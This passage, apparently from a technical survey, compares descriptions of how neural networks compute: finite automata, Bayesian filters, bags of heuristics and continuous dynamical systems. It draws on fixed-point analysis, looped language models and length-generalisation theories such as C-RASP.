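The only one of the eight that had also passed the predictive test scored highest. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. However, it passed the predictive test only near the corners. In the interior, where a graded belief should matter most, position predicted worse than the best single feature. The judge also couldn't recognise the second-person corner, even in text that Levinson hadn't steered. This looks more like a switch between first- and third-person text than a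 probability distribution over three states. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and argues that confirming it would require text with known hidden states.

### A bag of heuristics

Some evidence suggests that language models combine many partial rules rather than use a single algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, solve problems such as 226 − 68. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late feedforward layers were enough to account for most of its correct answers.

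Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of matching answers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those between 140 and 160. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a higher score from all three, although none of them performs the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

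The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with those that fit the pattern. The researchers had drawn up the list of types by looking at neurons, which probably raised the figure. But the finding that so few neurons suffice doesn't depend on how the neurons were classified.

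A bag of heuristics can still produce predictions that look Bayesian. The scores are log probabilities, up to a constant, so adding them multiplies probabilities, as Bayes' rule does when it combines independent pieces of evidence. The two accounts differ on what happens inside the network. A Bayesian filter condenses the evidence into one state, so changing that state should change every prediction that depends on it, whereas changing one rule in a bag of heuristics should affect only the cases that rule covers.

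The evidence on pretrained models is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that different quantities steered the same model's output for different sources, as one would expect from a collection of rules. But the count directions that Chlon and colleagues edited carried most of the information behind the model's prediction, and language models fine-tuned to track shuffles learned a single systematic method. Arithmetic is also a limited test of belief tracking, because each problem is only four tokens long and has no hidden state to track.

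## When is a network better described as a continuous dynamical system?

Calling a recurrent network a dynamical system explains little without a short description of how its state changes over time. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) explored the idea that we can learn how a network computes by studying its fixed points and how its state moves near them.

### Fixed points and the flow around them

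To find the fixed points, a researcher holds the input constant, so that the update becomes h → F(h), and searches for states where F(h) = h. A program starts from many states that the network visits and adjusts each one to reduce |F(h) − h|², the squared distance that the state moves in one step. States where this distance is small but not zero also matter, because the network's state changes slowly near them.

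The researcher then linearises the rule, replacing it near each fixed point with a matrix J that contains the partial derivatives of F. A small displacement δ from the fixed point becomes approximately Jδ after one step. In some directions, called eigenvectors, J only rescales the displacement, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues show what the network keeps and what it loses:

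| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small displacement |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Halves at each step, so the network forgets it |
| 1 | Stays the same, so the network remembers it |
| 2 | Doubles at each step, so nearby states separate |
| −0.5 | Halves and switches to the other side of the fixed point |
| Complex pair of size 0.5 | Spirals in towards the fixed point |

In the tanh machine for parity, the two attractors have an eigenvalue of 0.17 when the input is 0, so small errors shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step. A third fixed point, at 0, has an eigenvalue of 2 and pushes nearby states away on either side, so it forms the boundary between the automaton's two states. Here the fixed points and the automaton describe the same computation.

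The two accounts differ more for networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that recurrent networks do this by adding up evidence along a line attractor (reported in Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*). A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points. The eigenvalue along the line is close to 1, and the eigenvalues in other directions are smaller.

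As a simplified example, suppose the state consists of two numbers, s and r. The word "great" adds 1 to s, "dull" subtracts 1, and neutral words leave s unchanged, while r halves at every step. Every state with r = 0 is a fixed point for neutral words. If s starts at 0, it is 1 after two "great"s and one "dull", however many neutral words came in between. The sign of s determines the classification.

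In a trained network, the eigenvalue along the line attractor is unlikely to be exactly 1. If it is 0.99, half of the stored evidence disappears after 69 neutral words. If it is 0.999, this takes 693 words. An automaton could approximate the line with one state for each level of sentiment, but its transition table would list the effect of "great" separately for every level. The line attractor describes all these transitions as one movement along the line and predicts how fast the memory fades.

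The line attractor is compatible with Bayesian filtering. If the words are independent pieces of evidence about the review's sentiment, and each word moves s by the right amount, then s is the log odds that the review is positive. Each move along the line then applies Bayes' rule.

### Counting by shrinking and stretching

Motion towards and away from a fixed point can also store a number. In strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb, a network that has counted the a's can predict when the b's will end, but no finite automaton can do this for every n. Suppose x starts at 1, each a halves it and each b doubles it. Three a's take x to ⅛, and three b's bring it back to 1, which signals the end of the string.

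Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe a trained network with two hidden units that counts in this way. While it reads a's, its state approaches an attractor at (0.44, 0.03), switching sides at every step, with an eigenvalue of −0.775. The first b moves the state close to a repelling fixed point at (0.05, 0.41). Each further b pushes it away from that point, with an eigenvalue of −1.36. The product of the two eigenvalues is 1.05, so each b roughly cancels one a. The last b pushes the state over a boundary set by the output weights, so the network predicts an a.

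Networks trained on strings with n from 1 to 11 often correctly predicted strings with n = 12 and 13, and one did so for n = 18. An automaton with a separate state for each count in the training data would have no state for a twelfth *a*. Another training method, which kept random weight changes only if they improved predictions, produced a network that had encountered strings up to n = 42 and could predict them up to n = 49.

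Gradient descent repeatedly reached the counting solution and then moved away from it. To count to large numbers, a network has to shrink and stretch its distance from the fixed points slowly, so both eigenvalues must be close to −1. A slight change in the weights can then turn an attracting fixed point into a repelling one, and the network stops counting.

The same mechanism extends to strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. A machine with one stack can't recognise these, because checking the b's uses up the stored count before the c's arrive. Wiles and colleagues show that a recurrent network can count down along one axis while it counts up along another. In one example, the a's shrink a distance (eigenvalue −0.725) and the b's stretch it (−1.42), while the b's also shrink a second distance (−0.762) that the c's then stretch (−1.34). Each pair of eigenvalues multiplies to about 1 (1.03 and 1.02).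 Although this language is a level higher in Chomsky's hierarchy, the network needs only a second matched pair of eigenvalues to handle it.

In 1991, Jordan Pollack introduced the dynamical recogniser as a general description of such machines. It has a continuous space, a starting point, one function for each symbol, and an accepting region. To test a string, the machine applies the function for each symbol in order and checks whether the point ends in the accepting region. It behaves as a finite automaton if finitely many regions can stand for all the points it reaches. In the counting network, however, the states after 40 and 42 a's are extremely close together but require different outputs later. Dividing the space into smaller and smaller cells gives a series of automata, none of which is exact. Wiles and colleagues also cite work by Alan Blair and Pollack in which networks sometimes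 learned a language that no finite automaton recognises exactly, even though a simple automaton fitted the training data.

### Unlimited precision and Turing power

A single number can hold a whole stack of bits as well as a count. Let s = 0 stand for the empty stack:

| Operation | Calculation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a 1 | s/4 + ¾ | 0 becomes 0.75 |
| Add a 0 | s/4 + ¼ | 0.75 becomes 0.4375 |
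| Read the top bit | 4s − 2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.4375 gives 0 |
| Remove a 0 | 4s − 1 | 0.4375 becomes 0.75 |
| Remove a 1 | 4s − 3 | 0.75 becomes 0 |

Adding a bit to a stack stored as a number shrinks the old contents to a quarter of their size, and removing the bit stretches them back, as in counting. Two stacks can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the current position. A recurrent network of fixed size can therefore run any algorithm if its numbers have unlimited precision.

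*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proved that a network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced the number to about 1,000 and showed that the network's running time is proportional to the Turing machine's. Siegelmann's *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* gives a version with 886 units.

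A network's computational power depends on the type of numbers it uses as weights. According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021), networks with whole-number weights and on-off units are equivalent to finite automata, while networks with fractional weights and continuous outputs are equivalent to Turing machines. Arbitrary real weights add more power, because the infinite digits of one weight can encode information that no program could compute. In a polynomial number of steps, such a network can solve the problems in the class P/poly. These are the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

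Siegelmann also proved that the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so a finite run never needs infinite precision. But ordinary networks have far less precision than this requires. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, and each bit in the stack above takes two, so the stack overflows after about 12 bits. The Turing result describes an idealised network and doesn't show that trained networks work this way.

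### How noise limits the machine

Noise makes the precision problem worse. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied machines whose state stays within a bounded region and moves a little at random after each step. They required the machine to classify every string correctly with a probability at least a fixed margin above ½. They proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, such a machine can recognise only regular languages, however small the noise. Noise turns each state into a probability distribution, and a bounded region allows only finitely many distributions that differ enough for the machine to tell them apart reliably.

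If the noise can only move the state a small enough distance, a network can still recognise any regular language without error, as the tanh machine does for parity.

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, although large jumps are very rare. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that this noise makes a network much weaker than a finite automaton. Apart from a finite set of short strings, the network's answer can depend only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r. The network can recognise strings that end with 0, but it can't recognise parity or strings that begin with 0, although an automaton needs only a few states to recognise the latter.

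The proof relies on a small probability, c, that the noise sends the state to a random place that doesn't depend on where it was. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between the state distributions produced by two histories by at most 1 − c. After r more symbols, the probabilities of accepting differ by at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 0.01 and the network has to be right 75% of the time, its answer can't depend on anything more than 69 symbols back, which makes it a finite-window predictor.

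The window's length depends on c. If c is as small as one in a trillion, the window is about 700 billion symbols long, so the theorem sets no practical limit on a network with very little noise. The kind of noise also matters, since Siegelmann notes that a network with real weights loses no computational power if its only randomness is a unit that tosses a coin.

Wiles and colleagues accept that noise prevents networks from counting without limit, but don't think this makes a finite automaton the better description. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is also a finite automaton, with 2 to the power 2³⁵ states, yet people treat it as a Turing machine that sometimes runs out of memory. On this view, precision limits a continuous network as memory limits a computer. Noise can also change what a network learns. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that a little noise during training drove neurons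 towards the extremes of their range, which helped the networks' states form discrete clusters.

### Imitating an HMM with a single fixed point

Torre and colleagues studied a case where noise drives the computation. They trained recurrent networks to generate sequences like those of a hidden Markov model (HMM) by comparing batches of the networks' sequences with batches from the HMM. The networks' only input was Gaussian noise, and at each step they produced one of three outputs.

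In the simplest HMM, one state almost always emits output 1, the other almost always emits output 3, and the state switches with probability 0.05 per step. Other HMMs were chains of three to five states, a three-state HMM in which every state can lead to every other, and a four-state cycle. The networks reproduced the frequencies of the outputs, the transitions between successive outputs, and how often the output changed.

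Torre and colleagues found that the network had only one fixed point, rather than a separate attractor for each hidden state with noise occasionally moving the network between them. Without noise, the network's state converged to this point from every random starting point. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit, as the noise pushed it outwards and the recurrent connections pulled it back. The orbit's radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

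To see how the orbit produced discrete outputs, they measured how long it took, on average, for the most likely output to change from each starting state:

| Region of the orbit | Average steps before the most likely output changes | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow region | More than 8 | The state lingers, and noise determines where it goes next |
| "Kick-zone" | 2 to 8 | The state becomes unstable in a few directions |
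| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves almost deterministically to the next slow region |

The researchers then ran the network 30 times from the same state with different noise. The paths spread apart if they started in a slow region, but stayed together if they started in a transition.

In the network trained on two states, two groups of three neurons trigger the transitions. These "kick neurons" are silent in the slow regions, where their input is far below the threshold for activity. In the kick-zone their input is close to the threshold, so a little extra noise can switch them on. Two larger groups of neurons accumulate the noise, and each excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

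Interventions supported this account. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, or blocked the noise to the neurons that drive them, the state stayed trapped in its slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next slow region. Blocking the noise to neurons outside the accumulating groups left the switching intact.

The slow regions resemble an automaton's states, but they don't correspond one to one with the HMM's hidden states. For chains with more states, the networks varied the output probabilities more finely along the same orbit rather than adding slow regions. For the other two HMMs, the networks combined several orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions.

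The result also shows a weakness of fixed-point analysis. With the noise off, the network appears to lose all stored information and settle at one point, so a researcher who studied only that condition would miss the computation. The analysis has to use the inputs the network normally receives.

It is less clear how closely the networks imitate an HMM. In an HMM, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the source has been there. Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as nearly periodic, which suggests that a switch becomes more likely as noise accumulates. Their summary statistics don't directly test whether the chance of switching depends on time spent in a state. The networks generate sequences rather than predict them, so they never have to infer a hidden state from evidence. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the belief geometry in recurrent networks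 trained to predict.

### Time across tokens and time across layers

A recurrent network has one time axis, but a transformer has two. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes a trajectory along each. The horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's vector at one layer as the model generates text, and the vertical trajectory follows one token's vector through the layers.

Across tokens, the model applies the same rule at every step. But its state also includes the earlier tokens' vectors, so a plot of only the newest token's vector at each step shows a projection of the dynamics. A point that looks fixed in the plot may not be a fixed point of the model.

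Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the vectors that represent a prompt and compared the resulting trajectories. The trajectories stayed within a bounded region but separated in sudden jumps, which the researchers interpret as a sign of chaos, the exponential growth of small differences. A simpler explanation for the jumps is that generated tokens are discrete. A small change has little visible effect until it alters one token, after which the model continues a different text.

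The rule changes from one layer to the next because each layer has its own weights. Layer 6 may change a vector that layer 5 leaves unchanged, and the process ends after the last layer. Fixed points and long-run behaviour therefore have no clear meaning for an ordinary stack of layers.

A network whose layers all share the same function applies one rule repeatedly. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network approximates a differential equation, with each layer as a small step in time.

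### Looped language models

Looped language models reuse layers in this way, passing the vectors through the same block several times before producing a token, so they can do more computation without more weights. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these vectors settle in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They ran four models on 256 grade-school maths problems and measured how far the vectors at each loop were from those at loop 128.

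The vectors quickly settled in three of the models (Huginn-0125, a version of Llama retrofitted with loops, and Parcae) but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro. When the vectors settle, each layer in the block reaches its own fixed point, so the vectors trace the same cycle in every loop and the attention patterns repeat with them.

The models that settled all feed the original input back into every loop, which Ouro doesn't. Repeating the input can preserve the prompt's influence as a model settles. For example, suppose the state is a single number x and the rule is x → 0.5x + e, where e represents the prompt. Then x converges to 2e from any starting value, so the result depends only on the prompt. Without e, the prompt can enter only as the starting value, and the rule x → 0.5x erases it by taking every starting value to 0. Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer models and found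 that none was stable without the repeated input. Most designs were stable with it, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable either way.

For a full model, they write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Be + R

where A and B are matrices and R contains everything non-linear. The spectral radius of A is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If R is ignored, the state settles only if this radius is below 1. They measured 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for retrofitted versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2. At a radius of 0.48, a displacement eventually shrinks to about half at each loop. Huginn's figure is 0.24, but this model normalises its residual stream, so the equation doesn't strictly apply to it. The same is true of Ouro.

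These radii are weak evidence by themselves because R also affects stability. A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues provides better evidence. They replaced A with a single number in a small version of Parcae and trained models with values from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops. With a value of 0.25, the model's internal behaviour and prediction error stayed steady up to 128 loops. With a value of 1, the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the number of loops used in training.

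But a stable network can still give wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained small looped transformers to add four-digit numbers. With one placement of the normalisation step, the vectors drifted away and accuracy eventually collapsed, while with another placement the vectors stayed bounded but settled in states that gave wrong answers. On grade-school maths problems, Ouro's accuracy after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak. Training that penalised a large spectral radius and varied the number of loops reduced the drop to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%.

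Vectors can also oscillate on their way to a fixed point. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied this in FPRM and HRM, two looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Close to a solution, FPRM's state jumps from side to side, while HRM's spirals. In both, the oscillation fades more slowly than the rest of the motion, which delays convergence. If each loop multiplies the size of the oscillation by 0.95, reducing it a thousandfold takes 135 loops, compared with 20 if the factor is 0.7.

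Park and Rusch tested whether the oscillation caused the delay by halving or removing it once, close to the solution, and letting the network continue unchanged. The linearised rule correctly predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many fewer loops the network would need. In FPRM, removing the oscillation did not change the answer. But performance fell when they suppressed it throughout, starting before the answer had stabilised, so the early oscillation seems to contribute to the computation.

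They also built a network in which rotating the state in certain directions can't affect the answer. Its vectors may keep rotating after the rest of the computation has settled. A researcher who checked only whether the vectors had stopped moving would wrongly conclude that the network had not finished.

### When is the description informative?

One objection to this work is that every network is trivially a dynamical system. Chemnitz and colleagues agree that virtually any machine-learning algorithm can be recast as one, and add that most are too large and varied to analyse without simplifying them. The automaton description has the same problem, so it is more useful to compare simplified versions of the two descriptions.

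Wiles and colleagues compare the automaton and dynamical descriptions of the network that counted to 49. The automaton needs about 100 states, while the dynamical description needs four eigenvectors and the matching rates along them. The automaton lists what happens at each count, while the dynamical description also explains why the network can handle counts it never saw in training and why it eventually fails as the distances become too small.

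A short description can still be wrong, so it also needs to predict something the researcher didn't use to construct it. Park and Rusch's prediction meets this standard, because they calculated it from the rule near the fixed point before comparing it with the network's later behaviour. The evidence for chaos in language models is less informative, because many different computations could produce trajectories that separate but stay bounded.

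A continuous description is more useful when distances within the state carry information, as in counting and line attractors, or when we want to know how long a process takes to settle. It adds less when states form tight clusters and small differences within a cluster disappear. In the parity networks whose states merged during training, for example, a finite automaton already predicts the answers, and the dynamics mainly explain how the network corrects errors.

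Even then, the task doesn't determine the dynamics. Park and Rusch cite a 2026 study in which looped transformers with the same design, training objective and performance developed different kinds of motion, including some that never settled. A description that fits one of these networks may therefore be wrong for another.

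## Which model predicts how networks generalise?

On inputs like its training data, a network that has memorised a large table can be as accurate as one that has learned an automaton. The difference appears on unfamiliar inputs, where sequences are longer than in training, some symbols are corrupted, or the data come from another source. Each model of computation makes its own predictions about these cases:

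| If the network works like | Longer sequences | Corrupted symbols | A changed source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A finite automaton | Correct at any length | A wrong symbol can lead to a wrong state, which lasts until later input resets it | No effect if the rules for changing state stay the same |
| A parallel shortcut | Fails beyond the trained lengths, unless one program works at every length | Depends on the program; in parity, a wrong symbol changes the count | Errors on inputs with unusual statistics, such as rare counts |
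| A continuous system without error correction | Accuracy falls gradually as the state drifts | Small disturbances add up | Errors once the state leaves the region it visited in training |
| A Bayesian filter | Stays accurate if old errors fade | Discounts unlikely symbols, if it has learned that the source is noisy | Adapts to any source in the family it has learned, and fails outside it |

The rows describe ideal machines. A trained network may only approximate an automaton, so a slow loss of accuracy doesn't rule the automaton out.

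Earlier results fit several of these predictions. The parity network that was still correct at 10,000 bits behaved like an automaton, the filtering transformer's error grew smoothly beyond its training length, and looped models with a stable update stayed accurate when run for more loops than in training. Predicting which networks will fail on which tasks before anyone trains them would be a harder test of a theory.

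### Tasks ordered by machine

In 2022, Delétang and colleagues tested whether ordering machines by memory predicts how networks generalise. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, each classified by the weakest machine that can solve it. Some of the recurrent networks had a stack or a tape attached. The scores below are average accuracies, in percent, on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, after training on strings of at most 40 symbols. Each score is the best of ten or more runs.

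| Task | Weakest machine | Guessing | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track a position on a ring | Finite automaton | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 50 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Output a string twice | Bounded tape | 50 | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Sort symbols from a small alphabet | Bounded tape | 20 | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

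The simple recurrent networks and those with a stack or tape mostly performed as the ordering predicts. This is partly because the attached memories were designed to match particular machines, but the networks still had to learn to use them. When reversing a string, the stack network stored symbols until the input ended and then removed them one at a time, but it stored nothing on the stack when computing parity.

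There were exceptions, which the researchers explained only afterwards. No network with a stack or tape scored above 65% on solving equations for an unknown number, perhaps because this requires trying several values at once.

Transformers did not fit the ordering. They did badly on most of the automaton tasks but well on sorting, which only requires counting how often each symbol occurs when the alphabet is small. Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail on long strings because the numbers that encode each token's position take values that never occurred in training.

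### Tasks with short programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a different ordering. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. RASP-L is a version of RASP, the programming language for transformers, that uses only small whole numbers and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. For example, a program can look up the next position but can't calculate the middle of the input.

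The researchers found short programs for counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well on all four. The researchers found no short program for parity, addition, or copying a string with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on longer inputs on these tasks. On parity and addition, they did no better than guessing on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

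The two copying tasks illustrate the theory. If every symbol is different, the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and output the one after it. If symbols repeat, this lookup has several matches, so the network has to track exact positions.

Other researchers already knew that parity and addition were hard, so these results were a weak test of the theory. A better test was to change a task's format and predict the effect. Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit in the parity task and had the network write down the running answer after each 1, which makes a short program possible. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits were then perfect on 50. For the task of finding the most common symbol, they added written steps that seem natural to people but need a longer program, and the networks did worse.

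The theory also predicts that the training data affects how well networks generalise. Adding numbers in the usual order, with the highest digit first, has a RASP-L program, but a complicated one. Networks trained on random sums failed when a carry ran through more digits than in training. After training on sums with carries of many different lengths, they succeeded.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

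RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a counting language that avoids this problem. Its programs can compare counts, add them, and combine results with "and" and "not".

For example, a program of a few lines can check whether brackets match in a string of any length. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The brackets match if there are no such positions and the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

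Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. The learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. From the transformers that reproduce these outputs, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity, a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. For large enough n, this transformer is also correct on inputs up to length n, because only finitely many algorithms stay below a given complexity at every length. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so training on long enough inputs rules out all the wrong ones.

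The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, which uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, and it doesn't give the necessary length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) bounds that length for one class of C-RASP programs. The bound grows roughly as T raised to a multiple of K, where T limits the program's numbers and K is the number of attention heads the program needs.

Like parity, the flip-flop is a simple task with no C-RASP program, as Huang and colleagues proved. In this task, the tokens a and b each write a value, e changes nothing, and the network has to report the last value written. A program can count the earlier a's and b's, but it can't tell from these totals which came last. So C-RASP ranks tasks very differently from automata theory. It makes matching brackets easier than the flip-flop, even though matching brackets needs unlimited memory and the flip-flop needs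 only two states.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. They found programs for 13 of the languages in a version of C-RASP with limited access to positions, and proved that no such program exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages and failed to on the other four. However, another group had already published how transformers perform on these languages, so the theory partly explained known results.

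### Which automata can transformers learn?

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger test possible by giving an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. Before that, researchers had to find a program, or a proof that none exists, by hand for each language.

They also give a simpler condition that every such language must meet, which is that its automaton has no cycles and no hidden flip-flops. In a cycle, repeating the same input takes the machine through several states and back to the first, as a 1 does in parity. A hidden flip-flop consists of two states and two strings, where one string takes the machine from either state to the first, and the other takes it from either state to the second.

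Yang and colleagues compare two similar-looking languages. The first contains all strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the second all strings built from ab and aabb. The second language has a hidden flip-flop, whose two states are those reached after "a" and after "aab". From either state, reading "ba" leads to the state after "a", and reading "baab" leads to the state after "aab". In the first language, no symbol takes two different valid states to the same valid state, so a hidden flip-flop is impossible. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise on the first language and fail on the second, a difference that earlier theories don't explain.

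The researchers applied their algorithm to 125 regular languages, many of them randomly generated. For each language, they trained small transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a C-RASP program but soon collapsed on the others.

The algorithm classifies a language without using data from any network, so these are real predictions. But Yang and colleagues chose each network's size by its accuracy on the longest test strings, and their main plots show the best successful run. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, which show only that some networks generalise. The transformers also had no position encodings and were trained on the automaton's states instead of next tokens.

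C-RASP may be too strict a limit for some tasks. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) tested transformers on languages in which the number of a's, raised to a power k, must be at least the number of b's. C-RASP can't express these languages when k is above 1, because it can only compare sums of counts. Yet the transformers scored 94 to 97% in the generalisation test for k from 2 to 5. They might have learned a linear rule that is close enough at the tested lengths, but anyone using C-RASP to predict failure still has to explain these scores.

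A different network design can also change the predictions. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that networks repeating their layers more times for harder inputs generalised better than ordinary transformers on tasks such as parity, copying and addition.

### Do networks treat equivalent histories alike?

If a network has learned an automaton, it should give the same answers after any two histories that lead to the same state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into two tests. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two such histories. The distinction test checks whether, for two histories that lead to different states, the network finds the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

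Checking one token at a time can miss a complete failure. For example, in one possible game, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each sequence starts with an origin and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". The correct automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections, together with the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random journeys:

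| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of correct differences found) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three networks seem to have learned the map by the first two measures. The networks trained on shortest routes did badly on the other two, and even the third network treated equivalent histories differently about half the time.

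The low distinction scores partly reflect the training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, so it would also miss many of the differences. The training data doesn't explain the low compression scores, because the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. Without these detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of becoming a detour, and to less than 10% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random journeys still succeeded 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were detours. So the network with the best compression score also performed best when the source changed. The automaton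 account predicts this, but there were only three networks, and the difference in their training data could explain both results.

### Planets without gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined which assumptions shape how a network learns a new task from little data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

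Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance. When they searched for a formula that matched a comparison model, which received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law each time.

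Some of the failure may come from testing the network on force, which depends on a planet's mass. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so a network can predict orbits well without representing that mass. The five formulas may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because a search for a formula can give very different results when the predictions are poor. Still, the network also generalised badly when it learned simple linear functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

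In a similar test, an agent moved along a row of five cells, each with a random label. The networks trained further on a few examples, and the score measured how often they gave the same prediction for two histories ending in the same cell, with 1 being perfect. An LSTM scored 0.78, a simple recurrent network 0.57 and a transformer 0.48. Without the original training, the transformer scored 0.27, so it had learned something about the cells, but less than the recurrent networks had.

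In the board game Othello, networks that reconstructed a board incorrectly often still got the set of legal moves right. Vafa and colleagues therefore suggested that networks group together states with the same legal next tokens, and confirmed this with a new measurement on both tasks. But their broader conclusion, that the networks rely on task-specific heuristics, can explain the results only after the fact, because it doesn't predict which heuristics a network will learn or where they will fail.

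### Memorised sources or a general solution

A Bayesian filter's predictions for a new source depend on which sources its prior includes. Suppose a network learns from draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%. After three red balls and one blue, a filter whose prior is split equally between these two urns assigns red a probability of 0.89. A filter whose prior is uniform over all proportions assigns it 0.67. If the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, the second filter's prediction approaches 0.6 as draws accumulate, while the first filter's approaches 0.9 because its probability for the 90% urn approaches 1.

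Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when training leads to each of these solutions. They trained transformers on urns, on fitting lines to noisy data and on a classification task, varying the number of sources, D, and the number of training steps, N. The networks behaved like the memorising filter when D was small and like the general one when D was large. At intermediate values of D, they first learned the general solution and later switched to the memorised one, so they got worse on new sources as training continued.

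The researchers explain this as a trade-off. The memorising filter predicts the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every source. They give the log odds in favour of memorising as

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the memorising filter's advantage in average prediction error, and ΔK is its extra complexity penalty. Each filter's complexity is estimated from the size of a compressed program for it and raised to a power β. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two filters' predictions, with weights determined by η.

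Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using part of the data. The formula then predicted the networks' outputs for other numbers of sources and training steps, with an average R² of 0.97 on the line-fitting task. This is better evidence than a fit to all the data, but the researchers had already chosen the two filters because they matched the networks' behaviour.

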